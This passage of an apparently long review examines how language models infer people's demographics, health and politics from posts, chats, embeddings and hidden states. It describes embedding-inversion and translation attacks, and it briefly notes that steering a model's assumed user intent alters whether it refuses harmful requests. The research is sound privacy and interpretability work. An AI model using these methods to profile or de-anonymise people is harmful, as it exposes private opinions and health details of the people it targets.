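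That comparison is suspect because Gemma 4 also graded the free-text answers, including its own. Models trained on more text tended to do better too, but they were also newer and differed in other ways. All ten models are much smaller than those behind commercial chatbots, so the experiment is better evidence of what someone can do at home with one graphics card than of the best anyone can do.

Conversations with chatbots may reveal more than forum posts, since people discuss their health, work and families in them. Wang, Keedy and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Personal Information Exposure in Mental Health-Related Conversations with LLMs*, used simulated conversations instead of real patients. They drew 240 profiles from an American health survey and had Claude Sonnet 4.6 play each person in a conversation with GPT-5.4, which played the chatbot. Claude was told to treat personal details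 as private. GPT-5.4 then read each transcript, without the profile, and tried to infer 21 attributes. These included depression, counselling, age, occupation and marital status, but no political opinions.

The results show how much an accuracy figure depends on what it leaves out. When GPT-5.4 made a guess, its first guess was right 76.5 per cent of the time. But it found enough evidence to guess only 43 per cent of the attributes, so the share of a profile it recovered was

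0.43 × 0.765 = 0.33.

In the extreme case of sex, GPT-5.4 guessed in only a quarter of the conversations but was right every time, so its accuracy was 100 per cent and its recovery rate 25 per cent. Allowing three guesses per attribute raises overall accuracy to 94.3 per cent and the recovered share to 41 per cent, partly because some attributes have few possible values. The survey's measure of psychological distress, for instance, had only three levels, so three different guesses would always include the right one.

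Language models may also infer personal attributes more easily from a conversation in which another model plays a patient than from a real one. Wang and colleagues compared their simulated transcripts with real counselling sessions and found that both revealed about nine attributes on average, though different ones. The simulated patients said more about their symptoms and less about themselves. GPT-5.4 found evidence of the speaker's sex in 86 per cent of the real sessions and 25 per cent of the simulated ones.

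A chatbot can also steer a conversation towards what its operator wants to know. Staab and colleagues simulated this in 2023, with GPT-4 playing both a prying chatbot and users instructed to keep their details private. The chatbot worked out the users' location, age or sex 59 per cent of the time. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) scripted users who revealed their political views over several turns, then asked the assistants to place them on a scale from 0 to 10. The assistants treated the views as signs of a political identity. But these users had stated opinions on political topics, so the exercise doesn't show what an assistant could infer from a conversation about something else.

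### Political alignment from forum posts

Lee and colleagues came closest to testing opinions, in the study mentioned earlier in which models guessed whether forum users sided with the Republicans or the Democrats. The researchers used 22,265 arguments posted on Debate.org between 2007 and 2018 by the 3,511 users who had named one of the two parties on their profiles. These users were split almost evenly between the parties.

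Reddit has no such field, so the researchers used behaviour as a substitute. They gathered people who had commented on popular posts in r/Conservative and r/democrats, dropped those whose comments drew more downvotes than upvotes on average, and took a random thousand from each forum. They then collected up to 100 recent comments by each person from anywhere on Reddit, and dropped any that came from those two forums or fell outside set length limits. This left 993 presumed Republicans and 999 presumed Democrats. Because Reddit comments tend to be short, they joined each person's comments from the same forum into a single text.

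They gave the texts to GPT-4o and to Llama-3.1-8B, a much smaller open model, without training either for the task. For each text, the model named a party and rated its own confidence from 1 to 5. On single texts, GPT-4o's macro F1 was 0.647 for Debate.org and 0.624 for Reddit, and Llama's scores were 0.619 and 0.534. Guessing gives 0.5, so one text reveals rather little. But GPT-4o scored above 0.8 on the texts where it had the most confidence, and did no better than guessing where it had the least.

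To reach a verdict on a person, the researchers had to combine the verdicts on that person's texts, and they tried three ways. Suppose that a model labels three of a user's texts Democratic, with confidence 1, 1 and 2, and two of them Republican, with confidence 4 and 5. A majority vote makes the user a Democrat by three to two. A confidence-weighted average counts a Republican text as 1 and a Democratic text as 0, and gives

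(4 + 5) / (1 + 1 + 2 + 4 + 5) = 0.69,

which rounds to 1, so the user comes out as a Republican. The maximum-confidence method holds a vote only among the texts with the highest rating. Here that is the one rated 5, and the answer is again Republican.

The maximum-confidence method did best in 10 of the 12 combinations of model, site and type of text. On Debate.org it did so using only about 30 per cent of what a person had written. The table gives GPT-4o's macro F1 scores, and the rows that cover a whole user show the results of this method.

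| What GPT-4o read | Debate.org | Reddit |
|---|---|---|
| One text on any topic | 0.647 | 0.624 |
| One text outside the politics category | 0.619 | 0.606 |
| All of a user's texts outside politics | 0.685 | 0.799 |
| All of a user's texts on politics | 0.750 | 0.829 |

Since the two parties are about equal in number, a macro F1 of 0.685 means GPT-4o labelled roughly 69 per cent of the Debate.org users correctly. On Reddit, it labelled about 80 per cent of users correctly.

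Combining texts helped much more on Reddit, probably because the Reddit users had about 23 texts each and the Debate.org users about six. A test of GPT-4o on a fifth of the Reddit data at a time supports this explanation. Its score on single texts outside politics was still 0.606, but its score on users was only 0.689, presumably because each user then had fewer texts. Someone who has posted a few times is therefore a good deal safer than someone who posts every day.

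GPT-4o did only slightly better than much older methods. Lee and colleagues also trained conventional classifiers on texts by users whose party they knew. On single texts outside politics, the best classifier scored 0.612 for Debate.org, not significantly different from GPT-4o's 0.619, and 0.579 for Reddit, compared with GPT-4o's 0.606. GPT-4o's lead was larger when the predictions for each user's texts were combined, partly because it could weight its predictions by confidence and the classifiers gave no confidence ratings. With a plain majority vote, GPT-4o scored 0.642 on Reddit users and the best classifier scored 0.619. GPT-4o's main advantage is that it needs no purpose-built training data.

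### What gives people away

Some subjects reveal far more than others. On Debate.org, GPT-4o scored 0.742 using what people wrote about religion, almost as high as the 0.750 it scored using what they wrote about politics. It scored 0.698 with science and 0.687 with health, and lower with sports, music, fashion and films. The ranking was similar for both models and on both sites, so it seems to reflect the subjects more than the model or site. Entertainment revealed more on Reddit, where the posts are newer, than on Debate.org. Lee and colleagues think this may be because lifestyle has become more political.

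Discussions of a topic revealed more about people's opinions when their language resembled that of political debates and when more of the same people took part in those debates. These two factors go together, and they are hard to separate with only 22 topics to compare. People who argue about politics may use its vocabulary in other discussions, or they may prefer topics close to politics.

The researchers also averaged GPT-4o's confidence over all the texts that contained a given word. In discussions of cars, confidence was low for texts containing "car" and high for those containing "Tesla". Other high-confidence words were "Taylor Swift" in music, "boomer" in entertainment, "tax" in economics, "abortion" in health and "climate" in science. Democrats wrote about Taylor Swift and electric cars much more often than Republicans did, so mentioning them is a clue to the writer's party. But both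 parties used "abortion" and "minimum wage" about equally often, so GPT-4o must have relied on what people said about those topics.

A person who argues against a higher minimum wage in an economics debate has already stated a political opinion, so inferring her party from it is much like predicting one survey answer from another. Inferring her party from her taste in music is a different and more alarming possibility, which the researchers stress.

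"Outside politics" was a loose category. On Debate.org, the person who started a debate chose its label. On Reddit, GPT-4o sorted the forums by their descriptions, putting r/MarchAgainstNazis under society, r/climateskeptics under science, r/FOXNEWS under news and r/Anarcho_Capitalism under philosophy. Posts in any of these forums could be openly partisan.

Lee and colleagues anticipated the problem and ran a stricter test. They trained a classifier to recognise political texts, using half of the users, and then removed whatever it flagged from the other half's texts. GPT-4o's score for whole users was then 0.670 on Debate.org, barely lower than before, and 0.722 on Reddit, down from 0.799. Llama scored 0.657 on Debate.org and 0.745 on Reddit. On Reddit, about a quarter of GPT-4o's original advantage over guessing may therefore have come from political material. The share may be larger, because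 the classifier was not very good at recognising such material there (its macro F1 was 0.67) and must have missed some. A moderate signal still remains, enough to get about seven people in ten right when the choice is between two parties.

### Who is missing from the test

The researchers treated everyone in the study as a Republican or a Democrat, and the models had to choose between the two. Moderates, independents and people who don't care about politics never appear. In the survey data, independents were harder to predict than strong partisans, and the same is likely true here.

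Suppose a forum has 35 Democrats, 35 Republicans and 30 users who support neither party. A model that is right about 80 per cent of the partisans classifies 56 of them correctly. It also assigns a party to each of the other 30 users and is wrong every time, so its accuracy across the forum is 56 per cent. Its confidence ratings might help if they are lower for people with no party, but the study included no such people to test this on.

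Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the partisans in both groups are more willing than average to reveal or signal their alignment. The Debate.org users chose to put their party on a public profile and enjoyed arguing with strangers. The Reddit users had joined in at one of two partisan forums and won at least some approval there. Their other writing probably shows their politics more too. This makes them the wrong people for testing the risk to privacy, because people who keep their politics to themselves have the most to lose.

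The Reddit labels are also uncertain. To check them, five of the researchers read 50 well-received comments from the two forums and guessed which side each writer was on. They were right 85 per cent of the time individually and 92 per cent by majority vote. But the comments came from r/Conservative and r/democrats, so the check shows only that comments posted there look partisan, not how their writers vote or what they would tell a pollster. The forum data also date from September 2024, two months before a presidential election, when politics may have come up in more conversations than usual.

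GPT-4o may have been trained on some of the Debate.org material, possibly along with the writers' political parties, since the site was public and OpenAI doesn't disclose its training data. This is unlikely to explain the main result, because the scores were higher on Reddit, where many of the comments were probably too recent to be in the training data.

Party alignment is only a rough guide to a person's opinions. Knowing that someone is a Republican makes it more likely that she opposes same-sex marriage, but many Republicans support it. The study didn't test whether a model could identify which ones do.

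### Checking against what people say about themselves

The obvious remedy is to ask people for their views and then test whether a model can infer them. Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2025) did this in *Web-Browsing LLMs Can Access Social Media Profiles and Infer User Demographics*, using a survey that another team ran in 2018. The respondents, many of them British, came from an online panel and gave their Twitter usernames along with their age, gender, social class and politics. By the time of the new study, 1,384 of the accounts were still active. Alizadeh and colleagues gave the usernames to GPT-4o and o3, two OpenAI models that can browse the web, and scored them by the simple share of correct answers.

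| | GPT-4o | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Politics | 59% | 42% |
| Age | 72% | 90% |
| Gender | 78% | 79% |
| Social class | 88% | 65% |

The apparent finding that politics is much harder to infer than age depends on where the researchers drew the boundaries between groups. They counted everyone from 25 to 64 as one age group, and the median age in the survey was 33, so a program that always answered "25 to 64" would have done very well.

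The researchers reduced five survey answers on politics to three classes by merging the middle three. People who had called themselves "somewhat liberal" or "somewhat conservative" were counted as moderates, so a model got no credit for recognising the first group as liberal. Alizadeh and colleagues compare the scores with random choice, which would be right a third of the time. The fairer comparison is with giving everyone the most common answer. If 60 per cent of the users were counted as moderates, answering "moderate" every time would have beaten both models.

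The 59 per cent figure may be too high or too low. The researchers asked the question in six ways, and GPT-4o's accuracy on politics ranged from 34 to 59 per cent. The table uses the version that did best overall, which makes the models look more accurate. On the other hand, people had stated their politics about seven years before the models analysed their accounts, and some will have changed their minds.

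It is also unclear how much the models relied on people's posts. In a smaller experiment with fake accounts, X suspended many of the accounts, which left only a name and a picture visible. The models still guessed gender and politics about as well as they did for accounts with visible posts. Perhaps they were guessing from names and faces in the survey sample too.

The closest test from 2026 is in Zaman and Garimella's study, where 212 of the volunteers in India had also stated their religion and how they voted in the 2024 general election. Llama-3.3-70B inferred both from the volunteers' ChatGPT histories, with a weighted F1 of 0.52 for voting preference and 0.71 for religion. Weighted F1 is similar to macro F1 but gives larger classes more weight, so a model can score well by getting the most common answer right.

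For religion, this may be all that happened. About 80 per cent of Indians are Hindu. If the same was true of the volunteers, a program that answered "Hindu" for everyone would have a precision of 0.8 and a recall of 1 for that class, and an F1 of

2 × 0.8 × 1 / (0.8 + 1) = 0.89.

It would score zero for every other religion, so its weighted F1 would be 0.8 × 0.89 = 0.71, the same as the model's. The volunteers may have been more religiously mixed than the country, in which case this comparison understates how well the model did.

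Voting preference was the hardest of the six attributes to infer, but it was easier to infer from ChatGPT histories than from the same people's Google searches (0.46), YouTube searches (0.43) or YouTube viewing (0.29). Zaman and Garimella suggest that conversations supply context that short searches lack. Their filter removed statements about age, gender, family role, religion and ethnicity but wasn't designed to remove political ones, so some of the users may have told ChatGPT whom they supported.

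No study from 2026 seems to have had one of the most capable current models infer people's opinions from their ordinary writing, then checked its guesses against their own answers. GPT-4o dates from 2024 and Llama-3.3-70B is no longer close to the best models, so newer models may well do better. A convincing test would include people with no strong politics, ask them privately about particular issues, remove any posts in which they had already given their view, and compare the model's accuracy with that of always guessing the most common answer.

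Better models can't recover what the text doesn't contain, though. *Seeing Is Not Knowing* (Ding, Zelazny and colleagues, 2026) studied psychological states rather than opinions, but used much richer material than most studies. Eighty American adolescents with a history of depression or suicidal thoughts shared about 2.4 million private Instagram messages and filled in eight questionnaires. Ten language models read the messages and predicted the questionnaire answers. They did better on things that show up in messages, such as bullying and discrimination, and worse on how the adolescents felt about their lives. For example, when friends sent supportive messages, the models often predicted that the person felt supported, even if the person had reported otherwise. Some predictions were close to the true scores on average but hardly distinguished one adolescent from another.

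Opinions raise the same difficulty, because a post records only what someone chose to write for a particular audience. A regular on r/Conservative who privately supports same-sex marriage may never mention it there. A model that reads his posts will probably guess that he opposes it, and a researcher who labels people by the forums they use won't catch the mistake.

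## What embeddings and hidden states carry about a person

The models in the last section gave their guesses in words, but embeddings and hidden states can also carry information about a person. Both are lists of numbers, or vectors, that researchers call "representations". They differ in what information they hold and who can access them. Companies often store embeddings, and whoever runs a chatbot can inspect its hidden states during a conversation.

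| Vector | What it could disclose | Who can get it |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding of a survey question | Nothing about any respondent | Anyone with the question and an open model |
| Embedding of something a person wrote | The text, its topic and signs of its author | The company that stores it, its database supplier and anyone who steals a copy |
| Hidden state of a chatbot during a conversation | What the conversation has given away so far | Whoever runs the chatbot |

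Kim and Lee's survey model also has a vector for each respondent, but building one takes her survey answers.

### Identifying an author from an embedding

To search its customers' messages by meaning, a company can turn each message into an embedding and store the embeddings in a vector database. Some companies keep the text themselves and send only the embeddings to an outside database service. This seems to protect privacy, since nobody can read a message by looking at a list of 1,536 numbers.

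A simple classifier can extract information about a sentence's author from its embedding. In *Information Leakage in Embedding Models*, Song and Raghunathan (2020) tried to work out who had written sentences taken from books by 100 to 800 authors. They trained a linear classifier on the embeddings of 10 to 50 labelled sentences per author and tested it on 250 other sentences by each. They counted a prediction as correct if the true author was among the classifier's top five guesses. With the most revealing embeddings, the classifier was 1.5 to 3 times as accurate as earlier methods, including a neural network trained on the raw sentences.

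Those embeddings came from models trained to give neighbouring sentences similar vectors. Neighbouring sentences in a book usually have the same author, so the vectors also encoded some of the author's style, even though the models weren't trained to identify authors. An attacker with a few dozen posts labelled by whether the writer supports or opposes same-sex marriage could train the same kind of classifier to predict that opinion, but Song and Raghunathan didn't test this.

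### Recovering the text itself

Inverting an embedding means reconstructing the text from it. Song and Raghunathan recovered 50 to 70 per cent of the words in a sentence, but not their order.

Three years later, Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues (2023), in *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, recovered whole passages by guessing and correcting. Their attacker has a stolen embedding e and can use the embedding model φ that produced it. The aim is to find the text x whose embedding points in the same direction as e, which means maximising

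cos(φ(x), e) = φ(x)·e / (|φ(x)| |e|).

Trying every possible text would take far too long, so the researchers trained one language model to write a first guess from the embedding alone. They then embedded the guess and gave a second model the guess, its embedding, the target embedding and the difference between the two embeddings. The second model wrote a corrected text, and they repeated the process up to 50 times. If the cosine similarity between the two embeddings reaches 1, the attacker can be nearly certain of having the original text, because two different texts almost never have the same embedding.

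With an open embedding model called GTR, the method's first guess never exactly matched a 32-token Wikipedia passage (about two dozen words), but the corrected text did 92 per cent of the time. With a commercial model from OpenAI, the method exactly recovered 61 per cent of passages of about that length, but only 8 per cent of passages averaging 81 tokens. Even in these longer passages, it got most of the words (a word F1 of 0.84).

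Partial recovery can still do harm. Morris and colleagues also inverted embeddings of hospital notes into which other researchers had inserted fake patient names. They recovered only 26 per cent of the notes exactly, but 89 per cent of the full names.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) tried the same method on newer commercial models, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. The table shows the share of texts recovered exactly, ignoring capitalization and surrounding spaces.

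| Embedding model | General instructions | Health-related instructions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small | 24.5% | 47.4% |
| Mistral's mistral-embed | 18.5% | 31.6% |
| GTR | 11.1% | 14.8% |

These figures are much lower than 92 per cent, but they don't show that newer embeddings are safer. GTR itself scored only 11 to 15 per cent in this test. Elaasar and Lopes allowed five rounds of correction and kept a single candidate text at each step, whereas Morris and colleagues allowed 50 rounds and kept several. In the earlier study, keeping several candidates raised exact recovery from 41 to 92 per cent, so an attacker who used more rounds and kept more candidates would probably do better. The health-related texts were requests to a chatbot, not medical records, and may have been easier to recover because many begin with stock phrases such as "What are the symptoms of". Training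 the attack on OpenAI's model took about two and a half days on five graphics processors.

### When the attacker doesn't know the embedding model

Different embedding models represent the same text with different vectors, so an attack trained on one model's vectors fails on another's. Someone who steals a company's vectors but doesn't know which model produced them, or can't query it, might therefore seem unable to extract information from them.

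Jha, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings*, found a way round this with a method called vec2vec. It uses two piles of vectors: stolen ones from the unknown model, and ones the attacker makes with a known model from unrelated texts. No text appears in both. The method learns to translate vectors from the unknown model's space into the known one's, under three constraints:

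- A second network must not be able to tell the translated vectors from real ones.
- Translating a vector there and back must return roughly the original.
- Vectors that were close together before translation must stay close together.

This can work because different models place meanings in similar positions relative to one another. If texts about hospitals lie between texts about medicine and texts about buildings in one model's space, they probably do in the other's.

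For models from different families, on texts similar to the training data, the translated vector was closer to the correct one than to any of 8,191 others in 82 to 100 per cent of cases. On hospital records, which were unlike the training data, the range was 1 to 60 per cent.

The researchers then tried to extract information from the translations. For each translated hospital record, they chose the ten disease descriptions, out of 2,673, whose embeddings were closest to it. At least one of the ten was correct for 9 to 36 per cent of the records when the two models came from different families. With the correct embedding model and no translation, the figure was 76 to 100 per cent.

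They also inverted translated embeddings of 50 emails from Enron, the bankrupt energy company. For the best pair of models, GPT-4o judged that the results disclosed something about the original for 80 per cent of the emails, but this could be very little. An email asking someone to approve an expense report came back as a garbled line about an upcoming expense statement, which reveals little beyond the subject.

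Other recent attacks need less preparation. *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026) describes Zero2Text, which requires no training and no leaked pairs of texts and vectors. A language model proposes sentences, and the attacker queries the victim's embedding model to learn which come closest to the stolen vector. All the attacks the paper compares need either access to the embedding model or some leaked pairs. Jha and colleagues' method needs neither, but it needs many vectors. It worked nearly as well with 50,000 vectors from one of the two models as with a million, but with 10,000 it almost never found the exact match.

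### What a leaked database would reveal

Someone who stole the embeddings of a forum's posts and knew which model had made them could recover, word for word, many posts of about a sentence, such as "I voted against same-sex marriage." They could recover perhaps half to four-fifths of the words in longer posts. A thief who couldn't identify the model could still learn the topics of many posts and occasionally a name, if the database was large. Morris and colleagues conclude that companies should protect embeddings as carefully as the text itself, and later work supports them.

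None of these experiments measured opinions. Topic is probably easier to extract than stance, because a statement and its opposite share most of their words. Kim and Lee's model may have confused "pro-choice" with "pro-life" for this reason. A thief who recovers the posts could give them to a language model, as in the last section, but couldn't expect it to infer opinions better than it would from the original text.

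### Probing a chatbot's hidden states

Outsiders can rarely read a chatbot's hidden states. Only the company that runs a closed model such as ChatGPT can read that model's states. Anyone can run an open model, but they need a user's conversation to reproduce its hidden states, and anyone who has the conversation can read it directly. The main reason to study hidden states is that they may show whether a chatbot adjusts its answers based on unstated guesses about the user.

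The usual tool is a linear probe. It multiplies each number in the hidden state h by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability with the same formula as Kim and Lee's model:

P(user is female) = 1 / (1 + e^(−w·h)).

If the hidden state were (2, −1, 0.5) and the weights (0.8, 0.3, −1), the weighted sum would be 1.6 − 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.8 and the probability would be 0.69. Training adjusts the weights until the probabilities fit a set of labelled conversations, while the language model stays unchanged.

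In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) trained such probes on Llama-2-Chat, an open model with 13 billion parameters whose hidden states each contain 5,120 numbers. They had no real conversations labelled with the user's details, so they used GPT-3.5 and Llama-2-Chat to write 13,900 imaginary ones. One prompt, for example, specified a male user and asked that the conversation reflect his gender. At the end of each conversation, the researchers added "I think the gender of this user is", or the same sentence with another attribute, and took the hidden state at the last token.

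The probes correctly identified age group in 98 per cent of conversations held back from training, gender in 94 per cent, education in 96 per cent and socioeconomic status in 97 per cent. The researchers took this as evidence that the chatbot has a "user model", an internal record of who it is talking to. They built a dashboard that displays the probes' readings during a chat and lets users change them.

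The software changes a reading by adding a multiple of a probe's weights to the hidden state, a technique known as steering. The researchers steered with a second set of probes, trained on the hidden state at the end of the user's message, because these steered better despite being slightly less accurate. When the researchers steered the chatbot towards opposite values of an attribute, GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to the values for 93 to 100 per cent of the questions, depending on the attribute. When asked about travel to Hawaii, the chatbot first offered direct and connecting flights, but said there were no direct flights after it was steered towards low socioeconomic status.

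### How much the words alone give away

Accuracies of 94 to 98 per cent are strong evidence of a user model only if a classifier with no access to hidden states or any language model would do much worse. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, trained such a classifier on the same conversations, using only counts of words, word pairs and short strings of letters.

| Attribute | Most common answer for everyone | Word and letter counts | Chen and colleagues' probes |
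|---|---|---|---|
| Age group | 25% | 98% | 98% |
| Gender | 50% | 92% | 94% |
| Education | 33% | 97% | 96% |
| Socioeconomic status | 33% | 96% | 97% |

Garg proposes judging any probe against a floor and a ceiling. The floor is the score that simple features of the input already reach, and the ceiling is the best score that the full input allows. The distance between them, the headroom, is the range in which a probe can show that the model has done more than pass on obvious cues. The share of the headroom that a probe recovers is

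(probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

For gender, the floor is 0.92 and the probe scores 0.94. The true ceiling is unknown, so Garg sets it to 1, which leaves a headroom of 0.08. The probe recovers

(0.94 − 0.92) / (1 − 0.92) = 0.25

of it, or 0.27 with Garg's unrounded figures. Someone who compared the probe with a coin toss would see a lead of 44 points, but its lead over word counts is two points, or about ten conversations in a test set of 480. Even that may be chance. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the floor runs from 0.89 to 0.94, so the share recovered could be anywhere from 0.45 down to zero.

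The word counts do so well because the conversations were meant to reveal the attribute. Counts from the imaginary user's messages alone work about as well as counts from the whole conversation. Some of the cues may also come from the way a particular model writes. When Garg trained the classifier on GPT-3.5's conversations and tested it on Llama-2-Chat's, accuracy was 88 per cent for age and 90 per cent for socioeconomic status, compared with 93 and 97 per cent when both sets came from Llama-2-Chat. The switch made almost no difference for gender.

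Chen and colleagues anticipated the objection that their probes were just picking up the raw text. They took the probes' higher accuracy at deeper layers of the model as a sign that this wasn't so. But accuracy would rise with depth even if the model were only gathering surface cues, because the last token is always the word "is". Its vector starts out the same in every conversation, and each layer mixes in more of what came before.

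These results don't rule out a user model in Llama-2-Chat. A chatbot that tracked its user's gender and one that merely passed along the words would both give a probe score of about 0.94 on these conversations, so the score can't distinguish them. Garg makes this point too, and adds that a proper test needs conversations whose wording doesn't reveal the attribute. The steering results are separate evidence that word counts can't explain. They show that shifting the chatbot's hidden states in a certain direction changes its answers, but not that ordinary conversations shift them that way.

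Garg also examined probes that other researchers had trained on comparisons of numbers to tell true statements from false ones, then tested on Spanish–English translations. The probes were right 97 per cent of the time on the translations, while predictions from word counts were no better than guessing, so wording can't explain the probes' accuracy.

### No more than the text, but easier to extract

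A hidden state can't contain more information about a person than the text from which the model computed it. If a supporter and an opponent of same-sex marriage type exactly the same messages, the model computes the same hidden state for both, and no probe can tell them apart. Information theorists call the general rule the data-processing inequality. For an attribute A, a text x and a hidden state h computed from x alone,

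I(A; h) ≤ I(A; x),

where I measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about the other. The rule applies to embeddings too.

A text can contain information about a person that is hard to extract. The words "hook turn" are a strong clue to where a commuter lives, but only to a reader who knows about Melbourne's traffic. A language model has learned such facts in training and can convert the clue into numbers that a simple classifier can use. Song and Raghunathan needed so few labelled sentences because the embedding model had already done most of this conversion. A company with millions of conversations could run a probe on all of them very cheaply, although each conversation would contain no more information than before.

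### Probes on real conversations

*User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation* (Holmov, Huang and colleagues, 2026) offers better evidence of a user model because it uses about 27,000 real chatbot conversations, along with 31,000 prompts designed to get around a chatbot's safeguards. The study covers three open models, each with seven or eight billion parameters, and 13 user attributes, including gender, education and trust in AI.

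They first trained probes in the older way, on prompts that began with an explicit cue about the user. These probes had a macro F1 of 0.98 or 0.99 on similar prompts but only about 0.4 on natural conversations, so they may be of little use when people don't say who they are.

One method compresses the hidden state at the end of a conversation from 4,096 numbers to 128 and inserts them into a second copy of the model. That copy, without the conversation, then answers multiple-choice questions about the user. Training adjusts the compression until the copy's answers match those the original model gives when given the conversation. Probes on the compressed vector had a macro F1 of 0.66 to 0.68 on natural conversations.

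That score measures how well the probe predicts the model's own answer about the user, which may be wrong. In Zaman and Garimella's study, Llama-3.3-70B often mistook women for men, and a perfect probe of this kind would have repeated all of those mistakes. The researchers' baseline was a probe trained on random vectors, which is much easier to beat than one based on word counts.

Steering gave stronger results. Editing the compressed vector changed 78 per cent of Llama-3.1-8B's answers about the chosen attribute, compared with 21 per cent for steering the ordinary hidden state and 13 per cent for a random change. The edit was not very precise, as it also changed 37 per cent of answers about other attributes. Holmov and colleagues also found that changing the intention the model attributed to the user could change whether it refused the same harmful request. Something like a user model seems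 to affect what these chatbots do, at least where the user's intentions are concerned.

### Political content and the user's politics

The evidence on politics mostly concerns text. In *Fine-Grained Interpretation of Political Opinions in Large Language Models*, Hu, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a set of about 10,000 left- and right-leaning statements on 17 topics and ran them through eight open models. One of their methods subtracts the average hidden state for right-leaning statements from the average for left-leaning ones, which gives a direction in the space of hidden states. A new statement's position along that direction indicates which way it leans. The researchers found separate directions for economic, diplomatic, civil and social questions, and could use them to steer the models' output left or right.

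Tam (2026), in *The Amplifying Mirror*, used 190,491 tweets from members of the US Congress, each labelled with its author's party. A probe on the hidden states of Llama 3.1 8B separated Republicans' tweets from Democrats' with an AUC of 0.945. When Tam asked the model directly for the author's party, it was right for 64.4 per cent of the tweets.

The two figures aren't directly comparable, but if each party's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, an AUC of 0.945 corresponds to about 87 per cent correct. That is still a large lead, and Tam concludes that the model encodes more about partisanship than its answers show. But the probe was trained on many thousands of labelled tweets, while the model got no examples. Garg's question applies here too, because members of Congress use party slogans and hashtags that a word count would catch. A probe might also learn the habits of particular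 politicians, unless it is tested on tweets by people who weren't in the training data.

Steering the model along Tam's direction changed what it wrote. Given the opening "Medicare for All would", it praised universal coverage when steered left and wrote "a nightmare for taxpayers" when steered right. It also attributed statements to real politicians and doctors that Tam couldn't trace to them.

The experiments don't establish Tam's claim that the direction is part of how models encode information about their users, because the model was reading tweets by people who weren't talking to it. A Democrat might paste a Republican senator's speech into a chatbot and ask for help rebutting it. The hidden states would probably reflect the speech's Republican content, and a probe trained on tweets could then label the user a Republican.

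To show that a chatbot tracks its user's politics, researchers would need conversations with people who had stated their views separately, including some who quoted the other side. A probe of the chatbot's hidden states would have to identify the user's own position, outperform a classifier based on word counts, and still work after the conversation had moved on to an unrelated topic, such as a recipe. Steering the hidden states along the direction the probe found would also have to change how the chatbot treated the user. Neither Hu and colleagues nor Tam ran such a test.

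## What an accuracy figure says about one person

Studies of opinion inference usually report one accuracy figure, averaged over many people and often over many questions. A person whose opinion has been guessed needs to know how likely that particular guess is to be right, which the average doesn't measure.

### Three yardsticks

An accuracy figure means little without a comparison. The lowest benchmark is the accuracy a program would get by giving everyone the most common answer. The next is the accuracy of guessing from demographics alone, such as age, sex, race and education. If a model with a person's full record does no better than that, the record has added nothing. The highest benchmark is retest consistency, which is how often people repeat their own answers when asked again later.

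If 900 people in a group of 1,000 agree that divorce should be legal, a program that answers "agree" for everyone is right 90 per cent of the time. But it has no information about any individual, and it is wrong about all 100 people who disagree. If people give the same answer 94 per cent of the time when asked again, the program's accuracy relative to that consistency is 0.90/0.94, or 96 per cent, which could be mistaken for near-perfect knowledge of them.

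Retest consistency is a practical ceiling on accuracy, but a model can exceed it. Suppose someone is undecided and has an 80 per cent chance of saying "agree" each time she is asked. Her two answers match with a probability of 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68, while a model that always predicts "agree" is right 80 per cent of the time. On the other hand, people may remember what they said two weeks ago and repeat it, which makes their opinions look more stable than they are.

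### How far a rich record goes

The best evidence on what a detailed record adds comes from digital twins, which answer new questions in a real person's place. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues built digital twins of 1,052 American adults. An AI interviewer spent about two hours asking each participant about their life, work, family and politics. The participants also answered the same questions from the General Social Survey twice, two weeks apart.

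The twins then predicted each person's answers to 150 of the survey questions. Some twins had only demographic details, some had the interview transcript, some had the person's other survey answers, and some had both the transcript and the answers. The researchers had already removed 27 survey questions that closely resembled interview questions. They first used GPT-4o and have since repeated the work with Claude Opus 5.5, a newer model from Anthropic.

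Participants repeated 79.5 per cent of their own answers. Dividing a twin's accuracy by this figure gives its normalised accuracy. GPT-4o with both kinds of record had an accuracy of 68.3 per cent, so its normalised accuracy is 68.3/79.5 = 0.86.

| What the prediction uses | GPT-4o, share correct | Normalised | Opus 5.5, share correct | Normalised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demographics | 56.2% | 0.71 | 60.4% | 0.77 |
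| Interview | 65.6% | 0.83 | 69.4% | 0.88 |
| Other survey answers | 64.9% | 0.82 | 69.3% | 0.88 |
| Interview and survey answers | 68.3% | 0.86 | 72.8% | 0.92 |

An earlier version of the paper put GPT-4o's normalised score from demographics at 0.74.

A score of 0.86 seems to suggest that the twin knows 86 per cent of what there is to know about a person. But giving everyone the most common answer is right 59.3 per cent of the time, and 59.3/79.5 is already 0.75. GPT-4o with demographics alone did worse than that. A fairer measure is how much of the distance between the most common answer and retest consistency a twin covers, which is the same calculation as Garg's floor and ceiling for probes:

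(68.3 − 59.3) / (79.5 − 59.3) = 0.45.

So GPT-4o with the fullest record covered a little under half the distance. Opus 5.5 covered about two-thirds, which is a real improvement but well below 92 per cent.

The 150 questions include facts and behaviour as well as opinions. Park and colleagues separate them using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement that would arise by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

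Zero means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The scores below are for Opus 5.5.

| | Demographics | Interview | Other survey answers | Both | Retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political attitudes and vote | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.56 |
| Social and moral attitudes | 0.16 | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.62 |
| Facts and behaviour | 0.08 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.49 | 0.63 |

A model can learn a lot about the facts of someone's life from a two-hour account of it, but much less about their opinions. The transcripts contained or implied the answer to 70 per cent of the questions on facts and behaviour, but to only about a quarter of those on political, social and moral attitudes. People stated an attitude outright in only 1 or 2 per cent of cases. Other survey answers are the better source for opinions, as in the Debate.org and General Social Survey experiments.

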